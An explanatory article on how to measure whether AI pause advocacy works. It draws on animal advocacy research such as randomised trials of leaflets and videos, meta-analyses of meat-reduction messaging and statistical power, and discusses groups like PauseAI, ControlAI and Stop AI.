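# Measuring whether AI safety advocacy works, using methods from animal advocacy research

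## What it means for advocacy to work, and why animal advocates are the comparison

AI safety advocacy is public campaigning, lobbying or messaging meant to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. Pause advocacy is the part aimed at halting the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Organised pause advocacy began in spring 2023. Since then, campaigners have marched, briefed legislators and sent them well over 100,000 letters, mostly with no way of knowing what would have happened if they hadn't.

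Animal advocates have faced the same uncertainty for longer, and for over a decade some of them have paid researchers to reduce it. Those researchers have run trials of leaflets and videos, polled the public around the time of protests, and estimated how much it costs to help one animal. AI campaigners can borrow their study designs and learn from their many mistakes.

### The groups that campaign on AI

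Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a halt, one through an international treaty and the other through the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, so a stop at any of the three would stop the industry. Volunteers protest, lobby politicians and give talks on a small budget. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by the organisers da Rui and Fournes, puts total spending since 2023 at about $600,000 across more than 15 countries, and describes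 a London march of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest up to that time. By 21 November 2026, a PauseAI rally had drawn around 1,000, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. It asks for a global treaty and for federal and state safeguards on frontier development. It expects to have most of its effect by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable, so that milder safety laws pass more easily. Its programmes are media work, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. Its *PauseCon US* invited volunteers to Washington in April 2026 to learn lobbying and meet congressional offices.

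ControlAI, a non-profit with a small staff, works mainly by briefing lawmakers. It calls for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and declines to support measures that do not address extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and that more than 110 UK lawmakers supported its campaign.

Stop AI makes the most sweeping demands of the four. It wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI and destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its members barricade the entrances of AI companies. Its founders belonged to PauseAI until they pressed for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold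 it takes from a study of campaigns to overthrow tyrannical governments. It is unclear whether that threshold also applies to campaigns to ban a technology.

These groups are no longer the only ones pushing to slow or restrict AI. In July 2026, employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help slow the industry down, as Euronews reported in *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In October, protesters nationwide called for a freeze, as KQED reported in *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). This wider support helps the campaigners but makes it harder to work out which of them caused what.

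### From activity to avoided harm

Advocacy can succeed or fail at several points. A group does something (activity). Some people notice it (exposure). Some of those people change their minds (attitude), and some of them do something they would not otherwise have done, such as writing to a legislator (action). A company or legislature may respond (decision), and the decision may or may not prevent the harm the group was worried about.

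Most of what the AI groups publish about themselves concerns the early part of this chain. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) lists two conferences, an open letter signed by 63 UK politicians and a large protest. ControlAI reports results further along it. It says that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, that constituents have used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to UK and US lawmakers, and that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. One supporter has tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI concludes that it has "proven that directly engaging democratic institutions" on extinction risk works. It has good evidence that lawmakers will listen and sign, but debates and a tabled amendment fall short of a decision.

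A politician can agree with advocates without acting on their behalf. Da Rui and Fournes report that at a PauseAI conference in Brussels, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. A survey of her attitude would have recorded a success. PauseAI bases its strategy on the belief that advocacy usually fails between agreement and action, and that politicians need organised voters behind them more than they need better arguments.

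Suppose a group spends $50,000 on video adverts for a bill to pause frontier AI. The campaign could show good results at most stages and still achieve nothing.

| Link | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100,000 people watch to the end | $0.50 per viewer |
| Attitude | Support among viewers rises from 50% to 54%, or 4,000 new supporters | $12.50 per supporter |
| Action | One new supporter in 40 writes to a legislator, or 100 letters | $500 per letter |
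| Decision | Two legislators switch to yes; the bill still fails by 30 votes | No law |
| Harm avoided | None | – |

The group could truthfully report 4,000 converts at $12.50 each, but it has changed no law. The same two vote switches would have passed a bill that was one vote short, so the value of an extra supporter depends heavily on circumstances the group does not control. Even if a bill passed, a developer might move its training runs to another country. A study that measures only attitudes has to assume how they affect votes, laws and developers' behavior.

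Credit is also hard to assign. da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause: a public mandate, consensus among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. They think PauseAI can help supply three of these, and leave elite consensus and the technical framework mainly to policy organisations and experts. If all five are necessary, each contributor can reasonably claim that the pause would not have happened without it, so the shares of credit will add up to more than 100%.

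### Telling an effect from a coincidence

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the campaign, and the causal effect is the difference between that and what did happen. If a legislator who was going to vote yes anyway receives 500 letters and votes yes, the letters had no effect on the vote. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every study design is a way of estimating it. Campaigners often don't estimate it at all. For example, Stop AI credits the roadblocks of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, with ending new UK oil and gas licences, but doesn't estimate what the government would have done without them.

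A confounder is something that influences both the advocacy and the outcome, or coincides with the advocacy, so that an observer can mistake its effect for the advocacy's. PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street in September 2026. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had just signed up to its campaign, after news stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. A pollster comparing August with October could easily have credited the demonstration with a shift caused by the news. ControlAI's figure of one in two has a similar weakness. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, and some might have signed a statement sent by post.

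A randomised trial deals with confounders by assigning people or places to a treatment at random. For example, a researcher could randomly assign half of 2,000 volunteers to watch a video about AI risk and the other half to watch one about gardening. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in which video they watched, and both are equally exposed to the news.

Campaigners can rarely decide at random where protests happen. A natural experiment uses a chance event in place of random assignment. If groups plan marches in 50 towns on the same day and heavy rain keeps people away in 20 of them, a researcher can compare later opinion in the wet and dry towns. The comparison is sound only if the towns were otherwise alike and the rain affected opinion through the marches alone.

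A placebo test checks that kind of assumption by running the same analysis where no effect is possible. For example, rain on the June marches cannot have changed opinion in May. If the analysis finds an "effect" in May anyway, the wet towns already differed from the dry ones, and the June result is suspect too.

Studies use different scales, and researchers need a common unit to compare them. The standardised mean difference (SMD) provides one:

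SMD = (average in the treated group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If viewers of a video average 60 on a 100-point scale of concern, non-viewers average 55, and the standard deviation is 25, the SMD is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. A difference of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 also gives an SMD of 0.2.

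Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. At the conventional 5% threshold for significance, a trial with 200 people in each group would detect the invented adverts' rise in support from 50% to 54% only about one time in eight. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 2,450 people in each group. An advocate who runs the small trial and finds no significant effect has therefore learned very little and cannot conclude that the adverts fail.

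Advocacy can also backfire, which means it has the opposite effect to the one the advocates wanted. For example, a roadblock might leave delayed drivers less favourable to AI regulation than they would otherwise have been. A radical flank effect is an increase or decrease in support for moderate groups caused by the actions of more extreme groups in the same movement. Counts of signatures or members are almost useless for detecting either effect because they don't include the people who turn away.

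PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions after the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the two groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who has written on anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Neither provided data on how the attack affected public support for a pause.

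### Why animal advocates began to measure

Five organisations do much of the measuring for the animal movement. Animal Charity Evaluators reviews charities and recommends some of them to donors. Faunalytics, which began over 25 years ago as the Humane Research Council, brought market research techniques to advocacy. Humane League Labs is the research arm of The Humane League, a charity known for its campaigns for farmed chickens. Rethink Priorities builds cost-effectiveness models for several causes, including animals, and Social Change Lab studies protest movements.

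Much of the pressure to measure results came from donors. For decades, according to Faunalytics' *AI In Animal Advocacy*, animal advocates were content with tactics that "felt good but didn't necessarily deliver results". From the early 2010s, effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given sum, pushed them to think quantitatively. Many of its donors earned high salaries in the technology industry and wanted evidence that their gifts had an impact. Their money shifted animal advocacy towards farmed animals, which suffer in the largest numbers, and towards interventions with countable results.

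Research still receives a small share of the money spent on farmed animal advocacy. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* puts it at about 3% of $220 million in 2021 (roughly $6.6 million) and 4% of $260 million in 2024 (roughly $10.4 million). By comparison, 4% of everything PauseAI has spent since 2023 would be about $24,000.

Animal Charity Evaluators knows of no empirical study that directly tests whether measurement has made animal advocates more effective. In surveys and interviews, advocates say they use research, but mostly to adjust a message or tactic within a strategy they have already chosen. The clearest exception is the shift to corporate campaigns, a change of strategy that cost-effectiveness analyses encouraged. Funders may be easier to influence than advocates, and one funder can redirect many groups at once.

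In *Measurability is Doubly Important in Animal Advocacy* (2025), Emre Kaplan argues that animal advocates need measurement because animals cannot hold them to account, not only because donors prefer it. Kaplan describes critics who object that numbers miss the value of a social movement, ignore the experience of the people affected and reward groups for whatever is easy to count. Many of these critics would instead put members of the affected group in charge, because people know what is good for them, and rely on democratic control within the organisation to catch failures. Kaplan replies that no such safeguard exists for animals, because chickens cannot lead an organisation, attend a strategy meeting or complain that a campaign did nothing for them. Without measurable outcomes, funders would have only one another's opinions to go on, which favours charities with good connections. Kaplan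 accepts part of the criticism, and wants valid scales for attitudes and for the long-term strength of the movement alongside counts of animals affected.

### How far the comparison holds

Kaplan's argument also applies to AI, but less strongly. The people a pause would protect include the campaigners, and they can vote, organise and say whether they want one, though they cannot report whether a campaign made them safer. Someone who escapes a catastrophe because of a treaty has the same experience as someone who was never in danger, and people not yet born cannot report anything. PauseAI can learn through democratic control whether its supporters approve of its work, but their approval doesn't show that the work succeeds.

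The two movements have also developed in similar ways. Both began with demands that most politicians ignored, and both target companies as well as governments. Foot recounts that the first PauseAI UK protest, in 2023, consisted of two people. By September 2026, legislators in both the US and the UK had bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). People have also moved between the movements. Elmore worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank before leading PauseAI US, and has applied to AI a distinction familiar from animal advocacy. The "inside game" means working within institutions, for example by joining an AI company or drafting policy, and the "outside game" means putting pressure on them through protest and public campaigns. On this view the two help each other, because a company finds it easier to deal with moderates when radicals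 are also putting pressure on it. Others in AI safety have proposed copying the animal movement's corporate campaigns.

Advocates already use the comparison as evidence, often loosely. PauseAI has publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, in large part because Elmore condemned the character of people who build AI. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one participant doubted that abrasive moral condemnation had been very effective in animal advocacy. Another replied by invoking the radical flank effect and cited a rough consensus among scholars, but admitted to not having dug into the literature. Neither participant gave data to support these empirical claims.

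Differences between the two causes are a reason for caution about borrowing results, as distinct from methods. Much animal advocacy research concerns diet, which people choose several times a day out of habit and taste, and messages about it have small effects. None of the four AI groups builds its strategy on a comparable personal sacrifice. Telling a pollster that governments should slow AI down requires no sacrifice, so a message may shift opinion about AI more easily than it shifts what people eat, but the shift may also mean less.

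Public concern about AI is already widespread. PauseAI US says 70% of Americans want a pause, and PauseAI says lack of public support is not the obstacle. These are campaigners' readings of the polls, but if they are even roughly right, it would be more useful for a trial to measure how much people care, whether they act and whether the issue affects their vote than whether more of them agree.

AI safety advocates also have less time. Over three decades, animal advocates have won thousands of public pledges from companies to change practices that affect the welfare of chickens, so researchers have time to check whether the companies keep them. Stop AI wants to act as though smarter-than-human AI could arrive within a year or two. On that timeline, a ten-year panel study would report too late to be useful.

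The hardest difference to deal with is the small number of decisive actors in AI. Hundreds of food companies buy eggs, so a researcher can compare those that faced a campaign with those that did not. A handful of developers, three firms in the chip supply chain and a few governments will largely decide whether frontier AI development pauses, and there would be at most one global treaty to study. The final outcome is also harder to measure, because an auditor can count hens before and after a farm removes its cages but cannot count the catastrophes that a treaty prevented.

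## Randomised trials of messages about eating animals

Leaflets and videos are the easiest kind of advocacy to test in a randomised trial, because a researcher can randomly choose who receives them. Animal advocates have tested them many times, and the results have become less encouraging as the trials have improved. A 2021 review of 100 studies concluded that appeals to animal welfare seem to reduce meat consumption, at least in the short term. A 2025 review limited to stricter trials found that the average effect of such appeals was close to zero. Maya Mathur, a statistician at Stanford University, worked on both reviews.

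### Leaflets, videos and pledges

Bianchi, Dorsel and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, reviewed attempts to persuade people to eat less meat and found only two studies of written messages about animal welfare. In one, the same readers saw each condition in turn. In the other, researchers compared readers' answers before and after reading. Readers in both studies said they intended to eat less meat, but neither team checked what anyone ate or bought.

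Animal charities had produced far more evidence, mostly in reports they published themselves. The weakest evidence concerned pledges. A charity invites people to try a vegan diet for a month, asks them what they ate before and after, and credits the pledge with the difference. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found seven reports of this kind and excluded them from its main analysis. People who sign up for a vegan month already want to eat less meat, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether they would have done so anyway.

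*The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* (2025) reports a trial in which French university students either pledged to cut down on meat or stayed on a waiting list. During the month, the pledge group cut its consumption by more than the waiting-list group did. Three months later, both groups were eating less meat than at the start, by the same amount. A before-and-after comparison of the pledge group alone would have misleadingly suggested that the pledge had a lasting effect.

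Other early studies had different weaknesses. For a 2016 Mercy For Animals study of online cruelty videos, Cooney recruited people who wanted to help the charity evaluate its materials, as Seth Ariel Green pointed out in the discussion of *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2024). Such volunteers may be easier to persuade than the average viewer, and they can guess which answer the charity hopes for. Also in 2016, Norris and Roberts tested *Even If You Like Meat*, a 16-page leaflet. It had one of the ten largest effects in Mathur and colleagues' collection, but the study relied on readers' own reports of what they ate. In 2017 FIAPO, an Indian federation of animal protection groups, tested several messages, including a three-minute virtual reality film of factory farms. One of its estimates was very large, but so was the margin of error.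 Leaving that estimate out did not change Mathur and colleagues' pooled result.

Of the 100 estimates in the collection, 83 came from unpublished work such as charity reports and student theses. For 25 of those 83, the researchers had not assigned participants at random, and for 62 there was a high risk that participants had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, researchers had shared their data for 48 of the 83 unpublished estimates, compared with 5 of the 17 in journals, and had more often registered their analysis plans in advance for the unpublished work.

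### The 2021 review of appeals to animal welfare

Mathur and colleagues searched eight academic databases and the websites of 24 nonprofits for studies of messages that mentioned or showed farm animals. They ended up with 34 articles containing 100 separate estimates, which they call studies, from 24,817 people. The messages included leaflets about factory farms, mock newspaper articles, and photographs of meat dishes beside the animals they came from. Half of the messages took 90 seconds or less.

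They pooled the results as a risk ratio, the probability of low rather than high meat consumption in the treated group divided by the same probability in the comparison group. The pooled ratio was 1.22, so if 50 in every 100 people in the comparison group counted as low consumers, about 61 in every 100 would after a message. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.13 to 1.33. They estimated that 17% of the messages made low consumption less likely, but that only 4% did so by more than a small amount.

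However, the studies measured "consumption" in very different ways. In 57 of the 100 studies, researchers asked people how much meat they intended to eat. In another 41, they asked what people had eaten. Only two observed behaviour directly. One measured how much of a ham sample people ate, and the other recorded the share of purchased meals that contained meat. In 53 studies, the measurement came straight after the message, before most people could have eaten another meal.

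Mathur and colleagues found a weaker result in the better evidence. Without the studies of intentions, the ratio fell to 1.11, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.26 (a ratio of 1 would mean no effect). In the 21 studies with preregistered plans and open data, it was 1.09. Effects were about a fifth smaller in studies that waited at least a week to measure outcomes. They called the appeals only preliminarily effective and asked for trials that observe behaviour for a month or more.

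A Stanford news article, *5 Questions* (Digitale, 2021), gave the public a simpler version, opening with the finding that information about animal welfare can motivate people to eat less meat. Most of the underlying studies measured intentions to eat less meat rather than actual consumption. A group that shows people a video about AI risk and then asks whether they will write to a legislator would face the same problem, although it could avoid much of it by counting the letters sent.

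### How a trial comes to overstate an effect

Errors can still enter a trial after random assignment, and in studies of diet many of them push the estimate upwards.

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to report what they think the researcher or society approves of. It does little harm if both groups under-report meat to the same degree, because the difference between them stays about the same or shrinks. It is a bigger problem when the message itself changes what people report. Someone who reads a leaflet about suffering pigs and then gets a questionnaire about meat can probably guess which answer the researchers want, while people in the comparison group have no such clue. The leaflet reader may then report eating less meat, even after a week of eating as much as usual.

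Mathur and colleagues calculated that this bias could explain their whole result only if the messages raised the chance of reporting low consumption by at least 22% without changing actual consumption. That would mean 11 extra false reports per 100 people if half of the comparison group reports low consumption, or four or five if a fifth does. They had little evidence on whether messages distort answers that much.

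One remedy is to use records such as canteen sales, which don't depend on what people remember or choose to report. Another is to design the questionnaire so that people are less likely to connect it with the message. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, ran three randomised experiments with between 217 and 574 people each. They designed the first to minimise social desirability bias and asked about diet 12 days after the film. Its results differed from those of earlier studies, so they ran the second to find out why. In further trials by the same Stanford group, films raised interest in plant-based food but not consumption, according to *Humane and Sustainable Food Lab 2024 in review*.

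Dropout biases a trial by undoing the random assignment. Suppose 1,000 people get a leaflet and 1,000 do not, and 200 in each group cut down on meat for unrelated reasons. A month later, 60% of the comparison group return the questionnaire, at the same rate whether or not they cut down, so 20% of the replies report a cut. In the leaflet group, 160 of the 200 who cut down reply, because they are pleased to have something to report, but only 400 of the other 800 do. A cut is therefore reported in 160 of 560 replies, or 29%. The trial shows a risk ratio of 1.43, even though the leaflet had no effect and everyone answered truthfully. Dropout on this scale is common. Among the unpublished studies in the 2021 review that reported missing data, a quarter were missing about 60% or more.

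An effect may be at its largest when the follow-up is short. Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products*, gave volunteers free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes and information. At the end, they were eating 63 grams less meat a day than the comparison group, from a starting level of about 130 grams. Four weeks after the free food stopped, the difference was 39 grams. That is still large, but few advocates can afford to give people free food for a month. Same-day measurements can also miss people who pick the vegetarian lunch and then eat more meat at dinner.

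Publication bias distorts the whole collection of studies. Suppose a message has a true SMD of 0.07 and many teams test it, each with 66 people per group. Chance typically moves each team's estimate up or down by about 0.17. An estimate has to reach 0.34, almost five times the true effect, to be significant at the 5% level. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see only estimates of 0.34 or more, and the average of those estimates will also be at least 0.34.

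Statisticians can estimate the effect of publication bias by modelling how much more likely significant positive results are to be published than other results. They can also pool only the null and negative results, as a worst case. Mathur and colleagues did both in 2021. The uncorrected ratio was 1.22, the model gave 1.33, and the worst case was 1.07, so publication bias probably does not explain their result. But these checks cannot detect misreporting, because a leading questionnaire distorts published and unpublished studies alike.

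### What the stricter trials found

Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, set out to keep only trials that avoided the worst of these errors. To qualify, researchers had to have:

- assigned participants at random, with a comparison group that received no treatment;
- measured consumption at least one day after the treatment began;
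- included at least 25 people in each group, or at least ten clusters in total if they assigned whole groups such as school classes;
- aimed to reduce all meat and animal products, and not to replace one kind with another;
- made the study public in English by December 2023.

Attitudes and intentions no longer counted as outcomes. Self-reported diets still did, so the rules reduced social desirability bias without removing it.

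Thirty-five papers met the rules. They covered 41 studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants. Just over half of the papers had appeared since 2020. The median delay between the start of treatment and the last measurement was 14 days, and the longest was three years.

The pooled SMD was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy* translates this as roughly 50 people approached for each one who cuts down. The number depends on how many people would cut down anyway. It is about 50 if a fifth would, and about 36 if half would. Neither figure measures how much that person cuts down or for how long. For scale, Jalil and colleagues replaced an ordinary economics lecture with one on the health and environmental reasons to eat less meat, then tracked what students ate in the college's dining halls. Meat eating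 fell by 5.6%, an SMD of 0.11, and the effect lasted for three years.

| Trials pooled by Green and colleagues | Estimates | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 112 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Appeals to animal welfare | 65 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Appeals to the environment | 28 | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Appeals to health | 30 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Psychology, mostly social norms | 32 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
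| Choice architecture | 3 | 0.21 | −0.99 to 1.42 |
| Leaflets and other educational materials | 59 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| Videos | 16 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Red and processed meat only (separate trials) | 25 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.38 |

Many interventions combine several appeals, so the rows overlap. Researchers did not randomly assign appeals to populations, so a difference between two rows may reflect the participants rather than the message.

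Appeals to animal welfare, which were closest to the advocates' own reasons, had the smallest effect of the three. Leaflets and videos, which charities had handed out and advertised for years, had about as little effect. Green added in the discussion of the 2024 summary that the rigorous trials published by nonprofits such as The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and Faunalytics showed a small backlash on average. Green's impression is that many of these groups have since moved towards corporate campaigns and policy work, but Green does not know whether the trial results persuaded them.

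Choice architecture means changing the setting in which people choose, for example by putting the vegetarian dish at the top of the menu. It has the largest SMD in the main set of trials, but only two studies qualified, and the interval is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless. Later trials by the Stanford lab had mixed results. Serving spoons 25% smaller than usual cut meat consumption by 18% in one setting, but spoons half the usual size had no effect in another.

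When Green and colleagues loosened their rules to add 22 studies that had narrowly failed to qualify, usually on a single rule, the pooled SMD rose from 0.07 to 0.20. This suggests that earlier reviews found bigger effects largely because they admitted weaker studies. The correction for publication bias had made little difference in 2021, but this time it reduced the SMD to 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03.

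The article later appeared in the journal *Appetite*. Its headline numbers did not change, to judge by Faunalytics' summary of that version.

### When people swap beef for chicken

The 17 studies that targeted only red and processed meat had a pooled SMD of 0.25, more than three times the main result. But the researchers measured only red and processed meat, so nobody knows what participants ate instead. Green and colleagues think many switched to chicken or fish, which is easier than giving up meat and is what much health advice recommends.

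That could be worse for animals than no change. Suppose a steer yields 250 kg of meat and a chicken 2 kg. A person who replaces 25 kg of beef a year with chicken spares a tenth of a steer but adds more than 12 chickens. The number of animals killed would rise even if chicken replaced only 1% of the beef given up. Chickens and fish may also lead worse lives than cattle. Green and colleagues consider a society-wide switch from beef to chicken "probably a disaster" for animal welfare.

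Whether such a trial has succeeded therefore depends on what an organisation wants to achieve. One concerned only with greenhouse gases or heart disease could reasonably count it as a success, but an animal charity cannot tell without a record of everything the participants ate. AI campaigns could do similar hidden harm. If protesters persuade one company to drop a project and a less careful company takes it over, the campaign will look successful in a study that follows only the first company.

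### Whether a small effect leaves the problem unsolved

Wayne Chang, commenting on the 2024 summary, questioned its title. The pooled effect had a p-value below 1%, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would be rare if the interventions did nothing on average, and Chang asked whether the right conclusion was that they do work. Even a small effect can be cost-effective. Jalil and colleagues estimated that their lecture averted greenhouse gas emissions for about $14 a tonne, while Chang noted that many carbon offsets cost $100 or more.

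Green agreed that marginal changes are probably possible and that many of the interventions "work" in that sense. Green put little weight on the significance of the average because the trials were so varied and almost nobody had repeated one in a new setting. In the original analyses, 95 of the 112 results were null, although many of those trials were too small to detect a modest effect. "Unsolved" referred to the transformative changes that other researchers had claimed. Green would probably recommend expanding the lecture immediately if that were feasible, but it requires professors to give up a class.

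Chang is right that cost matters more than effect size, but the cost per convert depends heavily on which estimate a donor believes. Suppose a leaflet costs 50 cents to print and hand out. At an SMD of 0.07 and 50 people per convert, each convert costs $25. At the corrected SMD of 0.01 and about 350 people per convert, each costs about $180. A donor would also need to know how long the change lasts, which a typical follow-up of two weeks is too short to show.

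### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the meta-analysis. Both praised its subject and transparency but were critical on the whole (Reinstein, Capitán and Jané, 2025). They placed its methods at the 40th and 25th percentiles, and the work overall at the 75th and 39th.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* calls the paper's statistical analysis strong but objects to its literature search, which started from earlier reviews and used Google Scholar instead of the bibliographic databases, such as Scopus, that a standard systematic review would use. Jané (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, goes further and lists faults that undermine the paper's validity: it excluded small studies,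 used only one outcome from each study, guessed at many effect sizes and did not seriously assess the risk of bias.

Jané also criticised how Green and colleagues handled missing effect sizes. When a paper reported only that an effect was not significant, they entered an SMD of 0.01, which treats a guess as a measurement. Jané recommended multiple imputation, which fills each gap many times with different plausible values and carries the resulting uncertainty into the final estimate.

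Green replied in *Author's response to Unjournal evaluations of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (Green, 2025) and in the discussion of *Can we do useful meta-analysis* (Reinstein, 2025). Green argued that the literature runs to tens of thousands of papers, and that searching it by keyword would have been laborious and turned up few that qualified. Of the 985 papers the team screened, 73% came from earlier reviews. To guard against bias, the team relied mainly on strict entry rules instead of formally scoring each study. Green had already spent more than 500 hours reading about 1,000 papers, and the journal had accepted the article, so Green did not think it was worth doing weeks of extra work to satisfy two critics. Green invited anyone who disagreed to reanalyse the public data.

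David Reinstein of The Unjournal sympathised with much of this but wanted direct answers to the technical points. A team can set strict rules for including studies and also score each study for bias. The work is harder to build on if others can't repeat the search.

The criticisms would change the estimate in different ways. A formal assessment of dropout and selective reporting would probably lower it, since both tend to inflate results. Adding small studies might raise it, but publication bias is worst among small studies. Multiple imputation could move it slightly either way and would probably widen the interval. None of these criticisms is evidence that the messages have large effects, but they are good reasons to treat the range from 0.02 to 0.12 as less precise than it looks.

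Reinstein asked Green what "unsolved" means. It could mean that researchers have measured the usual approaches well and found almost no effect, or that they have measured them too poorly to know. A funder should drop an approach in the first case and pay for better trials in the second. Green thought the distinction was partly subjective, but said that the trials of animal welfare appeals, especially appeals from advocacy groups, lean towards evidence of no effect, while choice architecture has too little evidence to judge. Green would expect health appeals to older people and environmental appeals to the young to have real effects of a few percentage points. The intervals in the table support the first two judgements, but the third rests more on Green's knowledge of individual studies.

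### How many people a trial needs

The size of most of these trials explains much of the uncertainty. With n people in each group, the standard error of an SMD, its typical chance error, is about √(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The true SMD must therefore equal 2.80 × √(2/n), which rearranges to:

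n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ SMD² ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

Detecting an SMD of 0.07 takes about 3,200 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.07²), or 6,400 in all. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many.

| True SMD | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (red and processed meat) | 250 |
| 0.20 (with the weaker studies added) | 390 |
| 0.07 (all interventions) | 3,200 |
| 0.03 (appeals to animal welfare) | 17,400 |

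In Green and colleagues' review, the median trial that assigned individuals had 132 participants in total. With 66 people per group, a trial has about a 7% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.07, compared with about a 5% chance of producing a significant result if the message had no effect.

The formula also assumes that everyone stays in the trial and that researchers assign people one by one. If 40% drop out, researchers must recruit about 5,300 people per group to finish with 3,200, and even then the dropouts may bias the result. Assigning whole classes also raises the number needed, because classmates eat together and influence each other. With classes of 30 and a correlation of only 0.02 between classmates' diets, each group needs about 5,100 students.

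One commenter on Reinstein's article suggested a "megastudy", in which many teams test their ideas on one large population at the same time. Everyone would be measured in the same way, so the messages would be directly comparable. In the best-known example, Milkman and colleagues tested 54 ways of getting 61,000 gym members to exercise more. The commenter had seen the cost put at $2.6 million. That study averaged only about 1,100 people per intervention, but testing 54 messages about meat with enough people to detect an SMD of 0.07 would take over 170,000 people.

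Green's lab applied for a grant to run a megastudy on meat but then pursued something else. Green now doubts that researchers know which question to ask, and would first look for the ballot initiative that would help animals most while keeping high public support. People often vote to ban products they continue to buy, which some economists call the consumer-citizen gap.

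## Experiments with messages about AI risk

AI campaigns usually ask people to support a law or sign a petition, whereas animal campaigns often ask them to change what they eat. Researchers have tested AI campaign messages mainly in survey experiments, in which people read or watch a message and answer questions a few minutes later. These experiments can show whether a message changes people's answers, but few follow people long enough to see whether the change lasts or leads to action.

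### A politician's statement about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran one of the largest of these trials for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They surveyed 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. All three concerned work and the economy, so the trial does not directly test warnings about extinction.

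The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each written to match a statement. In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
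| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than these results. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. The optimistic one mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced one made them less willing to sign the optimistic petition. A campaigner who warned of job losses would have raised demand for government action without detectably reducing the number of willing signers. The margin of error was probably about 2.5 points either way, so a small rise or fall could have gone undetected.

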